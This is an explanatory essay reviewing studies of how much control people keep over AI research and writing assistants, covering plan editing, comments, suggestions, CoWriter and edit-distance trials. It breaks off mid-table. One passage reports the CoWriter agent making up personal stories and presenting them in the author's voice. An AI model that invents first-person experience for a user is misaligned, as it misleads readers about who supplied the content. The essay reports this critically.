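In the lab, participants gave almost every step to the agent, even steps that Cocoa had assigned to the participants by default. Some were curious how it would do, and others felt short of time. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more of the work for themselves: strategic decisions, arguments, experiments and close reading. One participant often kept the last step, because it concerned the main innovation and they didn't trust the agent with something nobody had done before. Another would have delegated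 more if the project had been at an earlier stage. How much people want to delegate evidently changes as they get to know a tool, so a single session is a poor way to measure it.

A study of seven volunteers from one field can show that a design is usable and suggest why people like it, but it can't show how often the design goes wrong. If one researcher in ten would run into a serious problem with Cocoa, there is a 48% chance (0.9⁷) that none of seven would, and a 19% chance that none of 16 would. The lab comparison also can't show which part of the design made steering easier, because the chat window used for comparison had no editable plan. One participant in the week-long study felt more in control, reporting "more faith that I was getting a good coverage of the field". That faith may have been justified, but nobody measured the coverage.

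### Editing the plan or supervising the run

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), a larger experiment, separated two kinds of involvement that Cocoa combines. In a simulation, 248 people completed six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and planning a trip, with an agent. About half could edit the agent's plan before the run started. Independently of that, about half supervised the run by approving each action, giving feedback on it, or specifying a different one. Nobody could return to the plan once the run had begun.

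The table shows how often the final result was correct, for all six tasks together and for three of them.

| | Left alone | Supervised run only | Edited plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Alarm (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

In the currency task, the agent's plan put buying euros and selling dollars in a single step. The agent took only one action per step, so it never made the second trade. Splitting the step would have fixed this, but few people ended up with both trades, even though the tutorial had covered splitting. In the trip task, the plan was fine, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people could correct this only during the run. The alarm plan needed no changes, and people who edited it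 made it worse. Averaged over the six tasks, the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance.

Whether editing plans is worthwhile depends on how often it rescues a bad plan and how often it spoils a good one. Let q be the share of plans with a flaw, f the chance that editing turns a failure into a success, and b the chance that it does the reverse to a good plan. Editing helps when

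q × f > (1 − q) × b.

When users did not supervise the run, editing the plan raised accuracy by 10 percentage points on the currency task, whose plan was flawed, and lowered it by about 10 on average across the three tasks with correct plans. If editing gains 10 points on flawed plans and loses 10 on correct ones, it helps overall only when more than half of all plans are flawed. This estimate favors editing, because accuracy was lower with editing on the other two flawed plans.

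These numbers come from GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model. A newer one should produce fewer flawed plans, which would make q smaller and careless editing more harmful. But the participants in He and colleagues' study were working on someone else's tasks. A researcher editing her own plan knows things the agent doesn't, such as which clinic used 999 for a missing reading, so her f is probably higher and her b lower.

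Taking part in planning also didn't teach people when to trust a plan. In all four groups, their judgments about whether a plan would work matched its rated quality only about half the time. Among those who couldn't edit the currency plan, 80% to 89% trusted it, though it never produced the right result for them. (The overall figure is somewhat harsh because it counts trust in the credit-card plan as a mistake. Experts had rated that plan mediocre, but it worked 78% of the time when left alone.) Ghosh and colleagues note that reviewing a plan means judging an approach instead of a result, and that people may accept a plausible plan as uncritically as a plausible draft. Developers who approve a coding agent's plan run the same risk.

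Editing plans also raised mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and supervising the run raised effort. People who did both took longer, so He and colleagues paid them for ten extra minutes on a half-hour study. These participants were also less confident in the plan and the run than people who left everything to the agent, although their results were no worse.

### Plans that feel like control

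Other studies of co-planning find that people like it, but there is less evidence that it changes what they produce. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) built a Plan Mode for Excel, modeled on the ones in coding tools. The agent first asks clarifying questions, then proposes a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps. If the user skips a question, the agent states an assumption in the plan instead of asking again. The user can run part of the plan, say up to step 4, and check the spreadsheet before continuing.

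Twenty-four people each tried Plan Mode and a version that started work immediately. They preferred Plan Mode on measures of creativity support and collaboration, and had less refining to do afterwards because they had answered questions at the start. The finished workbooks showed no notable differences. Kumar and colleagues work at Microsoft, which has since released the feature in Excel, so the lack of a difference in the workbooks is perhaps more convincing than the preference. Reaching a similar workbook with fewer rounds of correction is still a benefit if answering the questions takes less time than the corrections they replace.

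*SHRIMP* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for people directing a robot. They felt more in control when they could edit the robot's plan than when they saw no plan (p = 0.007), but editing the plan was more work than only viewing it (p = 0.002).

### Three levels of control over research ideas

Cocoa's users could ignore the controls they didn't want. *Who Owns Creativity and Who Does the Work?* (Liu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) instead assigned researchers to three fixed levels of control. The 54 participants, mostly PhD students, came from the natural sciences, computing, the social sciences and the humanities. Each had up to 40 minutes to turn a new idea in their own field into a research proposal. One AI agent suggested ideas from keywords, another wrote the proposal from the literature, and a third criticized it.

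Everyone could choose and change the starting idea. What they could do after that depended on the level:

- At the low level, the agents did the rest, and the researcher could only accept the result or ask for another.
- At the medium level, researchers could also select papers, request changes to a section and choose among suggested improvements, but they couldn't edit the text.
- At the intensive level, they could edit directly, highlight a passage for rewriting, answer the criticisms and write their own improvements.

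Liu and colleagues dropped three extreme sets of answers, which left 17 people at each level.

| | Low | Medium | Intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived creativity support (out of 100) | 59.7 | 53.1 | 63.2 |
| Perceived workload (out of 100) | 50.4 | 52.6 | 51.6 |
| Prompts for a full proposal, per hour | 11.8 | 6.3 | 5.6 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that perceived creativity support "does not simply increase linearly with greater control". Average scores were lowest at the medium level of control, but a dip of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.35). The intensive level scored less than 4 points above the low one, and the published averages and spreads give a 95% interval of roughly −11 to 18 points for that difference. More control might therefore have made perceived support noticeably worse or a good deal better. Liu and colleagues had calculated that they would need 160 people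 to detect a medium-sized effect, which wasn't practical with 90-minute sessions. They suggest that the medium level had enough controls to be a burden but too few to make people feel in charge. That may be true of such tools, but the dip they are explaining may be due to chance.

The records of what people did give clearer results. At the low level, researchers prompted for full proposals about twice as often, since they had no other way to change anything. At the medium level, they prompted for changes to a section 11.4 times an hour, compared with 7.1 at the intensive level (p = 0.028). People who can't edit a text seem to prompt again instead, so giving them fewer controls doesn't necessarily reduce their work.

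In the interviews, participants said their effort had shifted from coming up with ideas to checking them. A proposal now took little work to produce, but they had to check its citations, methods and feasibility. One participant was offered a study based on social network analysis and couldn't tell whether the method suited the question. More control sometimes meant more checking. When another participant highlighted one sentence to get more detail, the AI replaced the whole paragraph and lost information. These are people's own accounts, and no group worked without AI, so the size of the shift is unknown. The nearly identical workload scores are consistent with effort shifting rather than shrinking, but an insensitive questionnaire could also explain them.

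Ownership, the sense that the finished work is one's own, didn't closely follow the level of control either. Eight participants called their proposal human work, 16 called it AI work and 27 called it co-created. They disagreed about what counted as the work. At the intensive level, one researcher claimed 70% of the credit because the idea was theirs, while another gave the AI 80% because it had supplied the technical details. Some people at the low level felt the proposal was theirs because they had arrived with a well-developed idea. Liu and colleagues call ownership "negotiated" because people weigh where the idea came from against who did the writing, and an extra editing button doesn't change either very much.

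### How much control is enough

More control doesn't always improve results. In He and colleagues' experiment, people who edited plans mostly got worse results than people who didn't. *Human Tool* (2026) reverses the usual roles by having an agent divide up the task, track progress and ask the person for particular judgments. In a creative writing task, this arrangement raised the average quality score from 58.6 to 68.4 and lowered mental effort. The quality scores call for some caution because a language model gave them, but human judges also favored the results. Participants described the agent as a partner, so handing over the coordination doesn't seem to have made them feel sidelined.

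The best argument for control is that the person often knows something the agent doesn't. Feng and colleagues add that some steps are worth doing for their own sake, such as reading the key papers to develop judgment. Neither argument applies to every step. A researcher gains little from approving each search query, and a stream of requests can lead her to approve them without checking. The number of controls matters less than whether they come at points where she has something to contribute. The same holds for writing tools that lead an author from outline to draft, and for data-analysis interfaces that stop after each operation.

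He and colleagues found that supervising the agent as it carried out the plan helped more consistently than editing the plan beforehand, probably because people find it easier to spot a wrong itinerary than to foresee one. They suggest letting the agent do a complete trial run first, so that the user can see the outcome and decide where to step in. A trial run takes little effort for a literature search but is a bad idea for any task that overwrites data. Feng and colleagues recommend assigning risky steps to the person in advance, even if the agent could do them.

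They also suggest that people exploring an unfamiliar field, who don't aim to become skilled in it, may prefer fewer controls. But errors are hardest to see in such a field, as the participant with the unfamiliar network analysis discovered. A researcher in that position gains little from editing a plan she can't judge, and would do better to ask a colleague who can.

In her own field, the researcher with the missing readings can safely leave the topic list and the search to the agent, as long as she looks at the papers before it summarizes them. She should choose the starting papers herself, because she knows which studies resemble hers. She should also do the last step herself, however good the agent becomes, because she will have to defend the exclusion rule to a reviewer.

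## How writing assistants offer help: comments, questions, suggestions and drafts

Suppose a researcher has settled on an exclusion rule and needs to write it up. An assistant can point out problems in her paragraph, ask questions until she has written it, suggest a few words at a time, propose a rewrite, or draft the text with her from the start. As the assistant supplies more of the wording, she types less but has more to check.

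The form of help may also affect whether writers feel the text is their own. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) argues that people feel more ownership of results they have deliberately shaped, so the size, timing and visibility of suggestions matter. When writers can't easily see what the assistant contributed, they may feel less responsible for the text or be unsure what to disclose.

### Comments

*PaperMentor* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that comments on AI research papers and leaves all the revising to the author. It runs inside a version of Overleaf, an online editor for LaTeX papers, and its comments appear in the margin like a supervisor's. Twelve agents read the paper at the same time. Seven take one section each, three look at style, formatting and figures throughout, and two apply the conventions of the type of paper and the conference. All twelve use a collection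 of more than 40 files of writing advice, which the team compiled from senior researchers' guides, published papers and conference reviews.

One sample comment on the sentence "Table 2 shows the results" is an instruction to open with the main finding and mention the table afterwards. Another is a question for an author who claims to have followed "standard practice" in tuning a model: which settings did they try, and how did they choose among them? Only the author can answer that, so a comment suits the problem better than a rewrite.

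For the evaluation, the team collected 70 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR and 10 student drafts. Fourteen AI researchers, from undergraduates to PhD students, were each to annotate four papers, which would cover at most 56 of the 80. For each paper, they rated 30 comments from PaperMentor and 30 from the same model (GPT-5.2) without the advice files. The two kinds of comments looked identical on screen.

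| | PaperMentor | Same model, no advice files |
|---|---|---|
| Valid (correct and relevant to the passage) | 67.5% | 61.0% |
| Actionable (clear about what to change) | 90.6% | 86.5% |
| Concise | 90.0% | 97.3% |

The advice files helped, but about a third of the comments were still wrong or irrelevant. In the table, 90.6% of comments were actionable but only 67.5% were valid, so at least 23% were actionable and invalid. In a typical set of 30, seven or more comments gave the author clear changes to make based on a mistaken or irrelevant point.

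An experienced author will dismiss those seven, but PaperMentor is meant for people who lack experienced mentors. Most of the raters were presumably at a similar stage, and a comment that convinces a PhD student might not convince a supervisor. Liu and colleagues measured the quality of the comments but not of revised papers, so we don't know whether following the comments improves a paper.

Comments have one safety advantage. The author types every change herself, so a comment can't change "fewer than two readings" to "missing readings" without her knowledge. This protects her less when the comment includes a sentence to paste in, as several of the published examples do.

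### Questions

In a "flipped" interaction, the person writes in response to questions from the model. *LLM Asks, You Write* describes a version called Guided-Writing, in which the model's questions keep users focused on their own text and the model also helps with inspiration and editing. For the methods paragraph, the questions might cover which patients the researcher left out, why she required two readings, and whether she chose that rule before or after seeing the data. At the third question, she may realize that her paragraph doesn't say when she chose the rule.

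Each participant in the experiment tried both Guided-Writing and the usual mode, where people prompt and the model generates. With Guided-Writing, they did more of the writing themselves and reported a stronger sense of agency, ownership and self-expression, with a similar mental workload. They were also more willing to take responsibility for the result, and two days later they judged the content more authentic.

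Questions are most useful when the author knows the answer but hasn't written it down. They are less useful when she is unaware of what she is missing, since the model can only generate questions about problems it detects.

### Suggestions that need the writer's action

Inline completion lets a person accept a whole suggested sentence with a single keypress. *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (Arnold and Kim, 2025) proposes two designs in which nothing gets written unless the person keeps making choices.

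The first design uses word buttons like those above a phone's keyboard. In an imagined example, a Wikipedia editor called Alex asks a chatbot to make the introduction to an article about a book more engaging. She gets an empty text box and a few buttons instead of a finished reply. Each button shows the next word or two the chatbot might write, and she can tap one or type something else. When the buttons show "revolutionized", "presents" and "is", she taps "presents". The next buttons show "a revolutionary", "an innovative" and "a groundbreaking", and she likes none of them. She realizes that she hasn't decided what should be engaging about the introduction, so she reads the rest of the article and types "a structured" herself. The bad suggestions helped her because they came while she could still change direction.

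The second design highlights words in Alex's text where an edit might serve her goal. Hovering over a highlight shows a hint, often a single word, of how the sentence could change. When "is" appears over "and", Alex sees that the sentence could describe the book directly. She writes the new wording herself, using "describes".

To compare such designs, Arnold and Kim define an amplification ratio:

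amplification ratio = information in the system's output / information in the user's input.

They measure information as entropy, which is higher when something is harder to predict. Suppose a 20-word sentence carries 100 bits of information. Clicking Accept or Reject supplies at most one bit, so the ratio of information in the sentence to information from the user is at least 100. If the user instead builds the sentence from ten two-word phrases, choosing each one with three buttons or typing something else, each choice supplies up to two bits. The ten choices together supply up to 20 bits, and the ratio falls to about 5.

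A low ratio means that the person steered the text, but she may not have thought about it. If she always taps the first button, her choices are completely predictable and supply almost no information, so the ratio goes back up. But if she taps at random, she supplies the full 20 bits without reading anything. Arnold and Kim acknowledge that people could still accept suggestions quickly and uncritically, and that even those who engage carefully might feel less ownership of the text or find their opinions shifted.

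So far only Arnold, Kim and a few others have tried the two designs, and only informally. They found both useful for trimming and clarifying sentences, and the buttons useful for writing a first draft from an outline. Neither helped with reorganizing a text, because both focus attention on the next few words. That narrow focus might help when writing an exclusion rule. If the buttons after "We excluded patients with" read "missing readings", "fewer than" and "incomplete data", the researcher has to choose among three rules that would make for different studies, and can hardly avoid noticing the choice.

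### Edits shown as a diff

*PaperDebugger* (Hou, Lin and colleagues, 2026) added diffs to Overleaf through a browser extension. An author highlights a passage and says what she wants. One agent criticizes the passage, another rewrites it, and a third prepares the change so that she can compare the two versions and insert the new one with one click. OpenAI's Prism offered a similar choice with its Keep and Undo buttons.

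Usage logs from May 2025 to January 2026 show 4,593 diffs viewed, 3,214 suggestions copied and 2,697 changes inserted. By the end of that period, the extension had 732 monthly active users. Hou and colleagues infer that authors often inspect changes before applying them, but an author may open a diff without reading it. Like acceptance rates, these counts don't show which changes were improvements. An acceptance rate can't be calculated from them either, since an author may view a diff twice or both copy a suggestion and insert it. The logs show that people use the controls, but no controlled study measured what they gain from them. Users complained that the suggestions sounded like computer science writing and that performance dropped on long documents.

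Besides polishing text, PaperDebugger can find related papers, compare their goals, methods and limitations with the author's draft, and produce a table the author can insert directly, along with advice on how to position the work. A diff is little use for checking this kind of help because it can't show which papers the search missed.

### CoWriter: an assistant that leads the writing

CoWriter (Amar, Lieber and colleagues, 2026) drafts whole paragraphs, but its designers want the author to stay involved throughout. They based it on Flower and Hayes's account of writing and on a later classification of how human teams write together. It has a chat, a shared document and a panel of source papers, and it divides the work among a leader, a monitor and a reviewer.

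The leader is the agent the author talks to. It reads the sources, writes and revises the text, and steers the work through seven steps. Its instructions pair each step with an invitation to the author.

| Step | What happens | What the leader invites the author to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal definition | Settle topic, audience and sources | Discuss the details and confirm the goal |
| 2. Brainstorming | Explore content that the sources support | Choose among angles and say what appeals |
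| 3. Outlining | Draft a structure | Compare structures and decide on the order |
| 4. Drafting | Write one paragraph, with citations | Choose points and phrasings, then review |
| 5. Review and revision | Check the draft against the goal and sources | Approve it or pick a revision |
| 6. Copyediting | Polish grammar, style and citations | Review and approve the text |
| 7. Final review | Get an independent critique | Decide what to do about each problem |

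Authors can skip steps, go back, or interrupt with their own request. After carrying out a request, the leader offers to continue with it or return to the steps. The leader is instructed not to draft a second paragraph until the author has reviewed the first, and to keep most chat messages under 60 words. The leader can fix typos without asking but needs permission to delete more than a paragraph or change the argument.

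The monitor watches the chat and the document. It logs the goal, completed steps and decisions, and reminds the leader of unanswered questions and possible next steps. It can also prompt the leader to act on the author's edits. For example, if she renames a character in one sentence, the leader changes the name everywhere else. This is convenient for names but riskier for technical terms. A researcher may change "missing" to "invalid" in only one sentence because the difference matters there.

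The reviewer sees only the current document and the writing goal, although it can look things up in the sources. It has no access to the chat, so the reasons that persuaded the author and the leader can't influence it. In one session it noticed that a draft warned all readers about passive scrolling, although the cited source had linked it to depressive symptoms in adolescents. The error was easy to miss because the warning had a proper citation. But the leader called the reviewer only 0.8 times per session on average, so at least some posts never had this check.

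CoWriter also links claims to particular lines in a source. The passages it cites average 205 words, which an author can read in about a minute.

### What the CoWriter study found

Amar and colleagues tested CoWriter with 14 master's and PhD students, who each wrote one blog post with it and another with a baseline. The posts were 750 to 1,000 words long and covered everyday subjects, such as smartphones and family life. Participants based each post on ten research papers and wrote as a popular blogger who mixes findings with opinions and personal stories. The study therefore provides some evidence about writing from sources, but the task differed from writing a scientific paper because participants had no results of their own to report and no reviewers to satisfy.

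The baseline had the same chat, document, sources and underlying model (Claude Sonnet 4.6). It lacked the seven steps, the invitations, the monitor with its log, the reviewer and the links to short passages. The study can't show which of these made the difference, because participants got either all of them or none.

| | Baseline | CoWriter |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations per 100 words from the agent | 0.24 | 0.57 |
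| Invitations that the participant took up at once | 47% | 57% |
| Successful engagements, all sessions | 109 | 235 |
| Participant's chat messages per session | 17 | 22 |
| Participant's own edits to the text per session | 24 | 15 |
| Session length (minutes) | 68 | 62 |

CoWriter had 2.2 times as many successful engagements as the baseline, where a successful engagement is an invitation that the participant took up directly in the next turn. Most of the increase comes from CoWriter issuing more invitations. Working back from the percentages, it issued about 410 and the baseline about 230, a ratio of 1.8. CoWriter's higher response rate accounts for the remaining factor of 1.2. The response rate is the more interesting result, because an assistant instructed to end every message with an invitation will issue more of them.

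Even so, the study counts very slight responses as successes, such as answering "yes" when asked whether to start the next section. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, did the counting, and its agreement with two human annotators was moderate (0.55, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

Participants also made fewer direct edits with CoWriter, although the difference could be due to chance. They seem to have controlled the writing by talking to the agent rather than by editing the text themselves. One participant "felt only like a reviewer" with the baseline, but with CoWriter felt that they were the one writing and structuring the ideas.

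In comparative ratings, eleven participants found CoWriter more engaging and two preferred the baseline. Eleven would be more comfortable publishing their CoWriter post under their own name without changes, and one would rather publish the baseline post. The baseline's clumsiness may explain some of this preference. It wrote one participant's entire post before asking how they wanted to proceed, and it kept deleting another's text when asked to shorten a paragraph.

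Five readers then compared 30 pairs of posts without having seen them written. Amar and colleagues report that the readers preferred the CoWriter posts for fluent language by a margin of 43% and for interest by 30%. On coherence and logical flow, the CoWriter posts did as well or better. Three of the five had taken part in the study. They didn't rate their own posts, but they had used both systems and might have recognized the style of each. Three language models used as judges showed similar preferences.

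Readers also tended to find more of the author's personal experience in the CoWriter posts, though that experience may not always have been the author's own. In one session, on children's play, the agent proposed three personal stories to fill an empty section. It then wrote one about a parent who pushed flashcards on his son, using names the participant had chosen. It is unclear from the log whether any of it happened. The instructions allowed participants to vary their stories, so nobody broke a rule, but a convincing personal voice is poor evidence of who supplied the content.

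### Which parts writers want to keep

CoWriter involves the author in all seven steps, but many writers care about only some of them. In *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025) studied which steps matter to writers. They analyzed 109 papers selected from 1,676 records, then interviewed 15 people who already used AI for writing.

In the interviews, people wanted to keep whatever they regarded as their main contribution. This is the ideas for writers concerned mostly with content, such as academics, and the sentences for writers concerned with form, such as novelists.

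| Part of the work | Content-focused writers | Form-focused writers |
|---|---|---|
| Coming up with ideas | Keep it, with minimal AI input | Accept prompts to get started |
| Organizing | Accept help, but keep the logic | Accept help that leaves the style alone |
| Setting goals | Keep it | Keep it |
| Writing the sentences | Willing to delegate | Keep it |
| Checking the text | Delegate grammar and clarity | Accept limited help |
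| Revising | Welcome help with clarity and length | Keep it, including deliberate rule-breaking |

A novelist who also writes research papers held both views. They were least willing to give up the wording of their fiction, but were happy to hand over most of a research write-up because its rigid expectations already made them feel less ownership of it.

The finding that academics put ownership of planning first is plausible and agrees with what the PhD students told Cocoa's designers, but only two of the 15 interviewees gave research papers as their kind of writing. All 15 were under 35, and a senior scientist who has spent decades refining arguments sentence by sentence might answer differently. Most of the quotations in the content column come from people listed as novelists, poets or other creative writers, some of them talking about their non-fiction.

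The literature review found that research prototypes for academic writing mostly hold back from writing the text. Of 18 such systems, 11 acted as coaches that guide the user through structured steps, and four wrote substantial text for direct use. That seems odd if academics are happy to delegate the sentences. But the academic category included essay-writing tools for students, who are supposed to be learning to write sentences. Across all 62 systems, only three helped writers with what Flower and Hayes called monitoring, which is the part that CoWriter gives to a separate component. (One researcher did all the classifying, so the exact counts are a bit uncertain.)

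The interviewees also felt that they kept ownership of their text if they could accept, reject or change a suggestion, and that they lost some if the AI wrote directly into the text. One interviewee said ownership lay in the "moment of decision" about each suggestion. On that view, PaperDebugger's Insert button and CoWriter's mandatory pause after each paragraph both preserve ownership, as long as people actually decide.

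### What engagement costs

Arnold and Kim acknowledge that their designs produce acceptable text less efficiently than a chatbot. Someone who wants a competent paragraph in ten seconds will find tapping out phrases annoying.

CoWriter seems to have avoided this problem. Nine participants found it less mentally demanding than the baseline, while three found the baseline less demanding. CoWriter's sessions were also no longer than the baseline's, but this is weaker evidence because participants had a target of 75 minutes in both sessions and probably used most of it. CoWriter's agent wrote about 5,100 words per session, compared with 7,000 for the baseline, and delivered text in smaller pieces. Replying to a short question may well be easier than reviewing a long draft.

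That result contrasts with the experiment in which editing an agent's plan raised mental demand and frustration, probably because CoWriter asked people questions they could answer easily, such as which finding they liked or what their own family was like. If an assistant asked a researcher whether her exclusion rule could bias the result, she might need an afternoon to reply. Engaging with an assistant on a scientific paper could therefore take far more effort than these ratings suggest, but it could also be more useful.

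How much engagement people want also varies from day to day. Reza and colleagues found that writers handed more of the work to AI when they were short of time, doubted their own skill, or trusted the AI, and when the text was unimportant. One interviewee who writes research papers sometimes lists points in order and has ChatGPT draft the text from them. Another would give AI almost all the work on a routine email but would only let it edit something important. Several wanted to switch suggestions off while concentrating. An assistant that ends every message with a question could easily irritate someone on a tight deadline.

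### Whether ownership reduces errors

In the CoWriter study, people felt much more ownership of their posts with CoWriter than with the baseline, but the quality of the citations hardly changed. An automatic test scored how well the citations supported the posts on a scale from 0 to 1. CoWriter's posts averaged 0.847 and the baseline's 0.841. The study therefore gives little sign that people look after a text better when they feel it is theirs.

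The comparison is somewhat unfair to CoWriter. The baseline cited whole papers of nearly 13,000 words, and a claim passes more easily if its support can be anywhere in a paper than if it must be within 205 words. That might also explain why CoWriter scored slightly lower for support when only statements with a citation were counted (0.62 against 0.70). CoWriter made claims much quicker to check, but there is no evidence that it made them better supported.

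Nobody counted the factual errors in the posts, but participants noticed some with both systems. One participant, who evidently read closely with both, reported that the baseline had confused two claims about people who ignore their partners for their phones. The same person caught a contradiction in CoWriter's output, which argued that the quality of friendships matters more than their number but then cited a study in which the number was crucial.

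Ownership could even make matters worse. A writer who planned the argument, chose the examples and approved every paragraph has good reason to feel that the text is hers, and she may take that feeling as a sign that the text is right. The study measured ownership mainly by asking whether people would publish the post as it stood, and someone who says yes is also saying that it needs no changes. In the silent-defect experiment, programmers who had missed an error were nearly as confident as those who had fixed one.

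Academics want to keep the planning and are most willing to delegate wording and revision, but revision can also change a paper's meaning. If a researcher chose the rule for excluding data herself, the paragraph describing it will feel like hers even if an assistant wrote the sentences. Yet shortening and polishing that paragraph can change "fewer than two readings" to "missing readings", which is a different rule.

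## What authors change in AI-written drafts

Authors control a finished AI draft mainly by editing it, so leaving it unchanged gives up that control. Software can record every edit, and researchers have used these records to measure how much authors rely on AI-written text. But the size of an edit is a poor measure of its importance.

### Counting edits

The usual measure is edit distance, or Levenshtein distance. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Suppose an assistant drafts "We excluded patients with fewer than 3 readings" for the researcher with the blood-pressure data. She might change it in either of these ways:

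| Edited sentence | Edit distance |
|---|---|
| We excluded patients with fewer than 2 readings. | 1 |
| We left out patients with fewer than 3 readings. | 8 |

The first edit corrects the rule and changes which patients are in the study. The second replaces one expression with another and leaves the rule wrong, but its edit distance is eight times as large.

A distance of zero is just as ambiguous. It can mean that the author checked every number against her records and found them all correct, or that she never read the draft. A large distance could come from a bad draft, a diligent author, or an author who prefers her own phrasing. Telling these apart requires knowing what was wrong with the draft, as the researchers did in the silent-defect experiment.

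### Weighting edits by effort

In *MindCopilot*, Fang, Tang and colleagues (2026) proposed two more refined measures for assistants that suggest text as a person types. One, the Hierarchical Acceptance Rate, is the share of suggestions that pass three layers of checks. The first layer rejects plainly unusable suggestions, such as those that repeat what the writer has just typed. The second rejects those that don't fit the document's format, style or level of detail. The third compares the suggestion's topic, key terms and intent with what the author wrote next. If the author wrote that X-ray diffraction confirmed a crystal structure and the assistant suggested electron microscopy, the suggestion would sound fine but fail the third layer, because the two techniques measure different things.

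A language model applies this checklist, so the rate is only a prediction of what writers would accept. Its verdicts matched those of experts on 69% to 82% of about 1,200 suggestions, depending on the model. Corrected for chance, the agreement was only 0.15 to 0.25, where 1 is perfect. The raw agreement was probably high because one verdict was much more common than the other.

The other measure, Knowledge-aware Editing Distance, gives more weight to edits that take more thought. Changing a laboratory temperature from 273 K to 298 K alters only two characters, but the author has to notice the mistake and look up the right value. In logs from an earlier co-writing study, the weighted distance correlated more strongly with editing time (0.69) than plain edit distance did (0.59). Both measures count only the edits people make, so they miss a wrong temperature that nobody notices.

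Fang and colleagues also had 30 people write with several versions of an assistant. Writers accepted 19% of suggestions from the simplest version that offered text unasked, and 28% from one that adapted to the stage of writing. Editing took about 31 minutes with the adaptive version and 46 with an assistant that waited for requests. These results suggest that well-timed suggestions save work, but they don't show whether the accepted text was correct.

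### A trial with 891 abstracts

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial on how people edit finished scientific text. The researchers had GPT-4o write a new abstract for each of 45 computer-science papers published in 2024, working from an excerpt of about 1,000 words, so that each paper had both a human and an AI abstract.

The trial had a 2 × 2 design. Authors received either human-written or AI-written abstracts, and the researchers either told them the source or didn't. The 297 authors, recruited online, had a background in computer science and degrees ranging from a bachelor's to a doctorate. Each edited three abstracts with the excerpts alongside. The editing tool blocked copying to stop authors from using their own AI.

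Authors earned $15 for taking part. They could earn another $15 if one of their three abstracts, picked at random, won over at least two of three reviewers, so they had a reason to edit well.

The 159 reviewers, mostly graduate students, compared each edited abstract with the published one without knowing whether a human or an AI had written the draft. They rated whether the edited abstract did justice to the research, from 0 (worse than the published one) to 100 (better), with 50 meaning equally good. A score above 50 counted as a vote to accept. Reviewers could earn an $8 bonus if their score on a randomly chosen abstract fell within 10 points of the panel's median, which discouraged careless scoring but also rewarded guessing what others would think.

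| | Human, source hidden | Human, source disclosed | AI, source hidden | AI, source disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited abstracts | 225 | 219 | 225 | 222 |
| Mean edit distance (characters) | 310 | 248 | 245 | 211 |
| Accepted by reviewers | 73.0% | 73.6% | 70.6% | 77.3% |

When authors didn't know the source, they changed about 65 fewer characters in the AI abstracts than in the human ones (p = 0.03). This is a small effect, about a fifth of a standard deviation, because authors varied widely in how much they edited. They also rated the AI abstracts more readable, at 73 out of 100 versus 68 for the human ones.

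Telling authors that a human had written the abstract reduced their edits by 62 characters (p = 0.045), again about a fifth of a standard deviation. Telling them that an AI had written it reduced their edits by 35 characters, which could easily be chance (p = 0.18). According to the paper's conclusion, authors edited AI abstracts more after disclosure, but its own averages show that they edited them less. If disclosure had any effect, it probably made authors more reluctant to change an expert's text.

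Hazra and colleagues report that authors edit human and AI abstracts by more similar amounts once they know the source, which is plausible but would need a bigger trial to confirm. The gap in editing shrank from 65 characters to 37, and the remaining gap wasn't statistically significant. But the published averages and spreads give a 95% interval of roughly −51 to 106 characters for the shrinkage, so disclosure might even have widened the gap. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since this calculation treats the three abstracts by each author as independent.

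When reviewers didn't know whether an abstract was written by AI or a human, their acceptance rates for the two did not detectably differ. They accepted AI abstracts 2.4 percentage points less often, with an interval from about 11 points less often to 6 points more often, so a moderate difference in either direction is still possible.

The high acceptance rates may also overstate how often reviewers preferred the edited abstract to the published one. Taken literally, the rates mean they did so about three times in four. But the question asked whether the edited abstract did the research "adequate justice", while the scale ran from worse to better, so some reviewers may have given a high score to an abstract they thought was merely adequate.

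### What was random and what wasn't

Hazra and colleagues assigned the source and the disclosure at random, so differences between the groups can be attributed to those two factors or to chance. They didn't assign how much participants edited, how readable participants found the text, or how much education participants had, so results involving these are correlations, even though the trial was randomized.

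Reviewers were more likely to accept AI abstracts that authors had edited more (p < 0.05). The editing may have improved the abstracts, but authors who edit more may also be better writers. For human abstracts, the scoring rule alone could create such a link. A human abstract that the author leaves unedited is identical to the published one beside it, so an honest reviewer should score it 50, which counts as a rejection.

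Acceptance of AI abstracts rose from 70.6% to 77.3% when authors knew the source, even though they made fewer changes. If more editing helps, acceptance should have fallen. Authors who knew the source may have chosen their edits better, or the rise could be chance (p = 0.08).

Authors with doctorates edited AI abstracts more than human ones (p = 0.012), the reverse of the usual pattern. Experience may help people see weaknesses in fluent text. But people with doctorates also differ from other participants in other ways, and this was a comparison within a subgroup.

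The trial also doesn't show whether light editing of AI text was careless, because nobody counted the errors in the drafts or how many the authors corrected. The authors were editing other people's research and had only the excerpt to work from. The researcher with the blood-pressure data would know that her rule was two readings, but a stranger would have to find that in the excerpt. Most authors kept much of the AI's wording. An automatic detector still classed 82% of the edited AI abstracts as AI-written when authors didn't know the source, and 77% when they did.

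### What the keystrokes add

An edit distance of 200 could come from reorganizing the argument or from replacing forty adjectives. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) used the trial's keystroke logs to distinguish these kinds of changes. They excluded 22 editing sessions that they judged to be AI-assisted despite the block on copying, which left 869 sessions containing 236,033 edits.

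They grouped these edits into 3,941 bursts. A new burst begins when the person pauses for more than two seconds or moves to another part of the text. An algorithm sorted the bursts by features such as length, position and type of edit, and the researchers gathered the results into four families:

| Type of burst | What the author does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Replaces words or phrases | 30% |
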